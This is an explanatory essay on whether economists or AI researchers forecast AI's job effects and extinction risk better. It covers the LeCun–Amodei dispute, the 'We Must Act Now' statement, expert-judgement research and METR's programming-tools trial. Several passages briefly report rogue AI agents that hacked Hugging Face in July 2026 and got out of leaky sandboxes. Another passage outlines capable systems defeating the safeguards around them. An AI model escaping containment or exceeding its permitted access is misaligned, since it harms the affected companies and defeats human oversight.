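# Economists, AI researchers and the forecasting of AI's effects on jobs and its risk to humanity

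## Who claims authority over AI's effects on jobs and over its risk to humanity

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either jobs or existential catastrophe. Forecasts about jobs estimate how many jobs AI systems will take over, what new work will appear, and how fast. Forecasts about existential catastrophe estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The same people often make both kinds of forecast, sometimes in a single interview, although the evidence about jobs, such as payroll records and the history of earlier machines, is hardly relevant to extinction. Forecasters also disagree about whose forecasts people should use.

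### The dispute of April 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, supplied the premise. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction*, Amodei described AI there as "a general labor substitute for humans" and suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years. The jobs figure therefore depends on a capability forecast, meaning a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. Deriving an unemployment rate from that forecast takes several more steps, each with its own evidence.

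Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind current AI, replied in April 2026 to a Fox News clip, about six months old, in which Amodei gave the same warning. LeCun used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs. In a post reproduced in Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*, he wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". He told the public to ignore Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, Hinton and himself on the subject as well, and to listen instead to five scholars of technology and the economy: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. On 20 April LeCun (2026) added that Hinton understood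 even less about the subject than Amodei did, and that people should listen to AI chief executives even less than to AI scientists.

LeCun's own argument is historical. In an exchange covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, he wrote that technology has always displaced some professions but has never caused long-term mass unemployment, and that AI is one more such technology. There are good reasons to send people to economists on this. Knowing how a neural network learns doesn't help much in predicting whether a cheaper service will attract more customers, or how long a laid-off accountant will take to find other work. But the historical argument depends on AI leaving people plenty of tasks that they do better than the machine, as earlier machines did. Amodei denies that it will, and labour economists have no special data on what AI systems will be able to do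 in 2029.

LeCun's forecast about jobs probably draws on his view of AI's capabilities. In an interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he said that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and that the present path will not lead to human-level AI for quite a while. Those are judgements about machine learning, his own field. In the same interview he called the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and argued that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. He is entitled to repeat what economists have found, but he was also making a jobs forecast after asking people not to take such forecasts from him.

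Economists also disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, summarised in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Acemoglu and Autor, both on LeCun's list, were among the 16, as MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) records.

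The disagreement also exists within Anthropic. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this finding with Amodei's warnings. McCrory also did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later, according to International Business Times UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'*. But it is too early to call Amodei wrong, because his forecast runs to May 2030 and McCrory was describing the present and the next twelve months.

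Amodei's emphasis has shifted, so anyone citing his forecast has to specify the month. In the spring of 2026 he described automation as a multiplier, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10% and produces ten times as much. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports his remarks alongside Altman's statement that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would have gone by then. By June Amodei was arguing for a universal basic income and wage insurance, and warning that significant job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

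Some people in AI safety would reverse LeCun's rule. A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argued that economists typically look back only about a hundred years and therefore expect roughly constant growth, whereas growth over a longer period looks more like an explosion. This criticism applies more to growth economics than to labour economics, and it does not show that AI researchers are good at forecasting employment. But it does identify a real weakness in any argument from past technologies, because the answer depends on how far back one starts and what one counts as similar.

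### Why the rule does not extend to existential risk

On jobs, LeCun could point to a discipline with decades of relevant cases. Nobody has a comparable record for existential catastrophe, because none has happened. The obvious substitute is to ask the people who build the systems, and they are deeply divided. Of the three who shared the Turing Award, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out, LeCun is the only one who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. He told her that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The "zero concerns" of the headline was his verdict on a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, among them the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.)

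When AI researchers disagree this much, the advice to "listen to AI researchers" gives little guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. Their average is about 5%, which is half the higher estimate, and the lower estimate barely affects it. Surveys can measure how widely such estimates vary across the field, but its most decorated researchers evidently still disagree despite their shared training.

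LeCun rejects warnings about AI's risk to humanity as confidently as he dismisses Amodei on jobs. Much of his case is about motives and consequences. He says that chief executives talk up the power of what they sell, that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push", and that talk of extinction frightens the public and depresses teenagers. All of that could be true and the risk could still be real. His remarks on the incidents have more substance. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked and got out because the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to hold them) were leaky and badly designed, so better engineering would have prevented it. That is a reasonable reading of the July attack. He and the worried researchers disagree about whether better engineering will also hold much more capable systems, and the July attack cannot settle that.

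Brynjolfsson, one of LeCun's experts on jobs, is listed as a signatory of the 2023 statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. His signature is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on LeCun's jobs experts about extinction too, but it does not show what probability he had in mind or what evidence he had that LeCun lacked.

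### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 economists made their own collective claim to authority. Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement that had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the release for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Acemoglu, Paul Krugman, Tyler Cowen and the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo all signed. Signatories with a direct stake in the industry included OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, according to Sophia (2026), reporting for Reuters. Bengio also signed, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026).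 LeCun had told people to ignore Bengio, among other scientists, and to listen instead to economists, two of whom signed the statement.

The four-sentence text says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks it lists include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. It ends with a demand that economists, policymakers and technology leaders act now to understand these changes and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

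The statement contains no probabilities, unemployment rate or number of jobs, and no date beyond the ten years in its opening. Its verbs are "may" and "could", so an economist who gives such a transformation a 5% chance can sign next to one who gives it 80%. Axios attributed the breadth of support to this brevity and vagueness. The statement is useful as a sign of what the profession now takes seriously, especially because Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson had long played down fears about AI and jobs, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking*. It is close to useless as a forecast, since almost no outcome could show it to be mistaken, and it does not address extinction.

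The objections that followed were mostly about policy. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ridiculed the suggestion that policymakers should steer a technology before they have any idea what they are doing, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) amounts to an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work, and that redirecting it therefore comes first. The two could disagree about whether to steer AI even if they agreed on every probability.

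Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, attributes the title quotation to Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, but the release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes it to Cunningham. In the release, Korinek says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Both men accept that economists cannot yet see what is coming. Korinek also thinks societies should act without waiting for certainty, which does not follow from the uncertainty alone.

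### The groups of experts

Six groups turn up again and again in these arguments.

| Group | What its members work on from day to day | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labour economists | How hiring, wages and unemployment respond to technology and policy, mostly from surveys and payroll records | David Autor |
| Growth economists and macroeconomists | What drives output, productivity and employment in a whole economy over years or decades | Philippe Aghion, Anton Korinek |
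| Machine-learning researchers | How to build and train AI systems, and why they succeed or fail at particular tasks | LeCun, Hinton, Bengio |
| AI safety specialists | How AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it | Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| AI company leaders | What to build, when to release it and how to pay for it, with sight of unreleased systems | Amodei, Altman |
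| Superforecasters | Probabilities for questions on almost any subject; they are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments | Nobody named so far |

Many people belong in more than one row. Acemoglu works on both labour and growth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee study what digital technology does to businesses and productivity, so LeCun's five "economists" are not five labour economists. Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026 and is on leave from his university. Cunningham, who has a doctorate in economics and used to work on OpenAI's economics team, now studies AI capabilities and how to measure them at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). It is therefore worth checking whether "an economist" works mainly on payroll data, growth models or AI benchmarks, since the term may mean any of these.

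### Basic terms

*Task exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could do or speed up by a stated amount. Estimates of it depend on how it is measured. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five measures, as Lichtenberg reported. Two use records of what people do with the AI assistants Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The others use human experts' views of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Those based on use give lower figures because they reflect *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available.

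The *labour force participation rate* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 work and 3 are looking for work. Participation is 63% and unemployment is 3 out of 63, or 4.8%. If five workers lose their jobs and look for new ones, unemployment rises to 12.7%, which is within Amodei's range. If the same five don't look for new jobs, unemployment rises only to 5.2%, but participation falls to 58%.

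*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technology's effect on growth. A country that produces 2% more from the same hours of work and equipment has raised its TFP by 2%. Employment can rise or fall when TFP rises, so a forecast of TFP cannot be used as a forecast of jobs.

The term *existential catastrophe* covers human extinction and also outcomes that people survive but from which humanity never recovers, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not count. People who quote a "p(doom)", an informal term for their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often don't say which event they mean.

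*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with clear outcomes, so we can learn very little about Amodei's calibration from one warning that something "could" happen. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to check one that came true, and humanity's survival through 2026 is almost as consistent with a 10% chance of extinction this century as with a 0.01% chance.

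A *conditional forecast* predicts an outcome assuming that a stated scenario comes true. Anthropic produced something like this in September 2026, when it outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of AI disruption (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). Conditional forecasts would also help with the April dispute between Amodei and LeCun. Amodei expects AI that can do most or all jobs within a few years and LeCun does not, so their unconditional forecasts of unemployment were bound to differ. If both forecast unemployment in 2030 assuming that such AI arrived in 2028, any remaining gap would be a disagreement about economics.

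## Divide each question into steps and ask who has evidence on each

A forecast of mass unemployment from AI combines several smaller forecasts. AI systems must become able to do the work well and cheaply enough, and employers must adopt them. Employers must then cut jobs instead of producing more, and the people they dismiss must fail to find other work. An estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI also has several parts. Hardly anyone has evidence on every part of either forecast, so it makes sense to ask who has evidence on each part.

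### From a capable AI system to a lost job

Suppose 100 clerks in an accounts department match invoices to orders, and an AI system can do 60% of their work in a test. The test measures the system's *capability*. Whether the company can use it depends on *reliability and cost*. If the system gets one invoice in fifty wrong and nobody knows which, a clerk has to check all fifty and much of the saving disappears. Even an accurate, cheap system changes nothing until the company buys it, connects it to its accounts and rewrites its procedures. This last step, *diffusion*, can be slow. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that electricity took decades to deliver its gains because businesses had to redesign their warehouses and workflows around it.

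The company must then *reorganise the tasks* within the job. It could keep 40 clerks, or keep all 100 and process two and a half times as many invoices, if it has the customers. You can't tell which from a figure for task exposure. *Total employment and wages* depend on what happens outside the department, where dismissed clerks look for work and cheaper bookkeeping may help other firms to expand. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", told Transformer that intelligent machines would learn any new jobs as well, leaving people "nothing to switch to". Wages might also fall instead of employment. The unemployment rate would not change if people competing with very cheap AI all stayed in work on pay they could not live on.

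AI researchers themselves put a long gap between capability and its effect on jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of these researchers. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and its median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Not all of those 69 years can be put down to diffusion, since the wording of a question can by itself shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and its human authors checked and revised it.)

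### From a capable AI system to a global catastrophe

One much-discussed route to catastrophe is an engineered pandemic. An AI system would need the *capability* to guide someone through making a dangerous virus. Either a user or the system itself would need *harmful aims*, such as releasing the virus. *Safeguards would have to fail*, including the system's refusals, the AI company's monitoring and the checks that suppliers of genetic material run on their customers. The virus would cause *harm on a global scale* only if it spread faster than quarantine and vaccines could contain it. The last step is a *failure to recover*, either because nobody survived or because the survivors could never rebuild.

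Much of this lies outside both economics and AI research. Virologists and epidemiologists know how viruses spread, political scientists study which groups attempt mass killing, and security specialists and safety engineers understand safeguards. When Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the July 2026 attack, his claim was about security engineering, so his Turing Award gives it no extra weight.

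The five steps describe only one kind of route. An accident can happen without harmful aims, and a permanent worldwide tyranny could arise without a great many deaths. Ruling out one route therefore lowers the estimate of total risk, but not to zero. The steps also affect one another, because a more capable system may be better at defeating the safeguards around it.

| Step | Evidence that exists | Who produces it | How soon we learn whether a forecast was right |
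|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs:** capability | Tests of AI systems on set tasks | Machine-learning researchers, testing organisations such as METR | Months for the next round of tests; years for "most office work" |
| Reliability and cost | Error rates in real use, prices | AI companies and their customers, software engineers | Months |
| Diffusion | Surveys of firms, records of use, histories of earlier technologies | Economists of technology, statistical offices | One to several years |
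| Reorganisation of tasks | Studies inside firms, job advertisements, payroll records | Labour economists, management researchers | Several years |
| Total employment and wages | Monthly surveys of households and employers | Labour economists, macroeconomists | Monthly for the totals; years to separate AI from other causes |
| **Catastrophe:** capability | Tests of hacking skill and of help with dangerous biology | Machine-learning researchers with security specialists and biologists | Months |
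| Harmful aims | Experiments on how AI systems behave; records of terrorism and state weapons programmes | AI safety specialists for systems; political scientists and intelligence analysts for people | Months for behaviour in tests; unknown for behaviour with real power at stake |
| Failure of safeguards | Deliberate attempts to break them, incident reports | Security specialists, safety engineers | Weeks to years |
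| Harm on a global scale | Past pandemics, wars and breakdowns of infrastructure; models of worse ones | Epidemiologists, infrastructure engineers, political scientists | Only smaller events give any check in advance |
| Failure to recover | Past famines, plagues and collapses of states | Historians, political scientists, ecologists | Never, if the outcome is extinction |

### When expert judgement deserves trust

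An expert can have evidence on a step and still forecast it badly. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition went right. They agreed on two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

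Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood tests came back positive, because sick babies show early signs and nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet both conditions, because any useful public information is already in the price.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how consistent a person's information is rather than how good it is. We therefore learn little from how sure Dario Amodei or LeCun sounds. Kahneman and Klein also call expertise "fractionated", meaning that professionals are good at some of their tasks and poor at others that look similar. Auditors can be reliable on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

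The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers disagreed about experts partly because some had studied clinical psychologists and others physicists. His evidence showed good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than behaviour, when the task repeats, when feedback and objective analysis are available, and when they can break the problem into parts.

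Forecasts about society mostly lack these features. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported a long study of experts' forecasts of strategic and economic events. Kahneman and Klein summarize it as showing that highly educated specialists were no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task is impossible. They may be right, but poor results from one set of experts cannot prove it, and superforecasters have since built records of high accuracy, mostly on questions with much shorter deadlines.

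Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied Shanteau's list to forecasts of when AI would match human intelligence. They found that only one feature, people's expectation of some errors, clearly favoured the forecasters. The worst problem was the lack of feedback, because no such machine had ever existed. In the 95 dated predictions they collected, experts often differed by fifty years.

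The same paper is often cited for a stronger but mistaken claim, that AI experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the two researchers had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether an expert had made a prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data were sparse, and the difference could simply mean that optimists choose to work on human-level AI. The correction does not affect the argument from Shanteau's list.

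Formal models can help where intuition is weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which simple formulas beat professionals' judgement in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that will not change enough to make it obsolete. Employment has the first two, but Amodei and the more relaxed economists disagree about whether it has the third. There is no body of similar cases for human extinction.

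### Which steps meet the conditions

People who run AI systems and pay for them are best placed to judge *reliability and cost*, because they use them for the same tasks thousands of times and soon see the errors and costs.

The evidence for forecasts of *capability* depends on how far ahead the forecasts reach. A machine-learning researcher who predicts next year's test scores will know next year whether she was right, although Sarma and colleagues warn that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release. A prediction that AI will match people at nearly all office work by 2030 concerns a single event with no precedent. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". People can forecast progress fairly well when it needs only more money and effort, but badly when it needs an idea that nobody has had yet. LeCun thinks the present path won't lead to human-level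 AI, so he and Amodei disagree partly about how much insight is still missing, and neither has a record of resolved forecasts on that question.

Economists have many past cases of *diffusion* and frequent data on *employment and wages*. In the US, government surveys reach about 60,000 households and 119,000 businesses and public agencies every month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). This feedback is prompt but noisy. The Bureau first estimated September 2026's gain in payroll jobs at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000, then cut it to 3,000.

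A bigger difficulty is that none of these data come from an economy with a general substitute for human labour. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who have seen hundreds of fires, but never one that weakens a skyscraper because its steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Labour economists are in a similar position, because the machines they have studied left displaced workers other jobs to move into. Economists can still use theory to think about a machine that does not, but they would be relying on reasoning rather than practised judgement.

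Forecasts can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if employers stopped recruiting graduates because a chief executive told them AI would soon do the work, they would confirm his forecast regardless of what AI could do. But if a warning of catastrophe leads governments to tighten safeguards and nothing happens, the warning will look like a false alarm, even if the safeguards worked.

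Among the steps to catastrophe, experts get the best feedback on *safeguards*. Attackers constantly probe computer systems, so security specialists often learn quickly where a defence is weak, though only against today's attackers. Intelligence analysts do some of the work of judging people's *harmful aims*, and they are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Epidemiologists can learn from real pandemics, but nobody designed any of those with an AI system's help, and no one in any field gets feedback on extinction.

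The difference in feedback also affects when governments can act. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to observed labour-market effects, such as displacement, while safety and security measures should respond to new AI capabilities and whether they change existing risks. A government that waits for unemployment to rise will help some people late, but one that waits for the last steps towards a catastrophe may have no chance to act.

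### Amodei's 10 to 20% in numbers of people

Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment, which Axios published on 28 May 2025, runs to May 2030. In November 2026 the US labour force was 170.5 million people and about 6.9 million of them, or 4%, were unemployed, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. If the labour force stays that size, 10% unemployment means 17.1 million people and 20% means 34.1 million, so between 10.2 million and 27.2 million more people would be out of work and looking for it. Unemployment would have to grow by an average of about 240,000 people a month to reach the lower figure by May 2030, and by about 650,000 a month to reach the upper one.

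Transformer reports that Goldman Sachs expected US unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. That is about 850,000 people. The unemployment rate passed 10% in 1982 and again in 2020, but it stayed above 10% for years only during the Great Depression.

Amodei also said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Even if everyone who lost such a job stayed unemployed, unemployment would reach 10% only if there were about 20 million of these jobs to begin with, or one in eight of all US jobs. Reaching 20% would require 54 million, or one in three, which is an implausibly large share for entry-level office work. Unemployment could therefore reach the top of his range only if many experienced or manual workers also lost their jobs, or if the first losses led to a slump in the rest of the economy.

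The table below applies the steps to the whole economy. The percentages are invented to show how the steps combine, and each applies to the amount left after the row above. The calculation starts from 163.6 million employed people and treats a given share of working hours as the same share of jobs.

| | Moderate AI | Strong AI | Strong AI, slow diffusion | Strong AI, fast diffusion, deeper cuts |
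|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours that AI can do | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Done reliably and cheaply enough | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| At employers that have adopted it by May 2030 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Turned into job cuts, not extra output | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Those affected who are still looking for work | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Added unemployed | 7.4 million | 13.1 million | 6.5 million | 27.2 million |
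| Unemployment rate | 8.4% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 20.0% |

With strong rather than moderate AI, unemployment rises above 10%, but if the technology spreads half as fast, unemployment stays below 8%. Amodei could therefore be right about the technology and still be wrong about unemployment. For unemployment to reach 20%, nearly every step has to turn out in favour of his forecast. AI would have to be able to do the work that fills 80% of all working hours. That includes a lot of nursing, building and driving, so it would also require capable robots. Four-fifths of the economy would have to adopt these systems within three and a half years, and employers would have to use most of the time saved to cut staff.

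The share of people still looking for work matters as much as any other row, and AI researchers have no particular knowledge of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.07 million unemployed people in October 2026, of whom 2.17 million had been unemployed for less than five weeks. If people keep entering unemployment at that rate, that total implies an average spell of about 16 weeks. If the average rose to 39 weeks, unemployment would reach 10% without any extra layoffs. Entry-level jobs may be more likely to disappear this way, since a firm can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone.

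The unemployment rate is also an imperfect test of Amodei's forecast. It fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026 because the workforce shrank, according to *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The rate could likewise stay below 10% if many people who lost their jobs to AI gave up looking for work, which would make the forecast seem wrong. It could also reach 10% because of a deep recession that AI didn't cause.

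Amodei knows the first two rows of the table well. As the head of an AI company, he sees systems before their release, along with their failure rates and running costs. He has a partial view of diffusion, because he knows who buys his company's product and how much they use it. His sales records may show that a law firm's staff use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, on contracts every day, but not whether the firm will take on fewer trainees next autumn or where the people it turns away will find work. Kahneman and Klein describe financial analysts who can judge whether a company will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced, and who find it hard to see where the first skill ends.

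On catastrophe, the same executive knows what his systems can do and what safeguards his own company has. He knows less about his competitors' safeguards, and epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether an engineered virus would spread faster than a vaccine could be rolled out.

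## Check each profession's past forecasts and its interests

Practice and feedback suggest which profession should forecast better, but economists and AI researchers have rarely forecast the same question about AI. The closest thing to a direct comparison is METR's 2025 trial of AI programming tools, and both groups' forecasts of its result were badly wrong.

### Two professions forecast one experiment

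Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools speed up programmers who already know their code well. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and help write). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

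To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + error,

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's advance estimate of the time needed without AI. The percentage change in time is then *e*^β − 1, and a negative figure means time saved. Including *F* corrects for difficulty. By chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, and a simple comparison of averages would have shown a difference of 34% instead of 19%.

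The forecasters were 34 economics experts, mostly academics and doctoral students, and 54 machine-learning experts from universities and leading AI companies. They received a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' average forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
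| Machine-learning experts' average forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The two professions' average forecasts were less than a percentage point apart, and both missed the result by nearly 60 points. Their ranges differed a little more. The most pessimistic economist expected tasks to take 82% longer, while no machine-learning expert in Becker and colleagues' study forecast any slowdown. That difference could come from a single economist, so it is weak evidence about economists in general.

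The experts had reasons for their optimism. Earlier experiments had found that AI shortened programming tasks by 21% and 56%, but those tasks were artificial, and one was to write a basic web server. The developers in METR's study worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of their knowledge of that code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent time checking and repairing its work.

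The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they were wrong about whether it helped overall, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback explains this well, because a developer who finishes a task in 70 minutes with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

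The trial is a limited test of which profession forecasts better, because all 88 experts were forecasting one result, and an unusual result could make them all look like poor forecasters. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial tested only one early step, whether a capable tool saves time in real use. It did not test whether firms buy such tools or whether programmers lose their jobs.

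METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when using the tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimates that the new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was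 probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

So the experts may have been wrong more about timing than about direction. Their original score still stands, because they were forecasting the effect of early-2025 tools, but the 19% should not be cited as AI's current effect on programmers.

### Simon, Hinton, Frey and Osborne, and Blinder

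Herbert Simon was both an economist and an AI researcher. He shared the Turing Award in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, he expected that well within 25 years machines would be technically able to do everything people did in organisations. He also expected full employment to continue because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains if each party does the work it is relatively best at. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at gardening. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for bookkeeping, and people can still find paid work as gardeners, though the principle doesn't determine their wages.

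Simon's forecast failed at the *capability* step. By 1985 no machine could do anything like the full range of office work. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. The strong growth in US employment between 1960 and 1985 did not test Simon's economics, because he had forecast full employment alongside machines that could do any work, and no such machines existed. Economists who use comparative advantage against Amodei today are relying on an argument that events have not yet tested.

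Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He based this on neural networks' rapid progress in recognising images, and AI systems have since matched radiologists at reading some kinds of scan in published tests. But Steve Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

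In Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026), Acemoglu points out that an X-ray technician also takes patients' histories, organises records and talks to other staff, so software that processes the images leaves much of the job in place. Radiologists likewise talk to patients and colleagues and carry out procedures. Hinton's forecast was therefore wrong mostly about *diffusion* and what the previous section called the reorganisation of tasks. If he meant the whole job, it was also wrong about capability. A hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of radiologists by the early 2020s.

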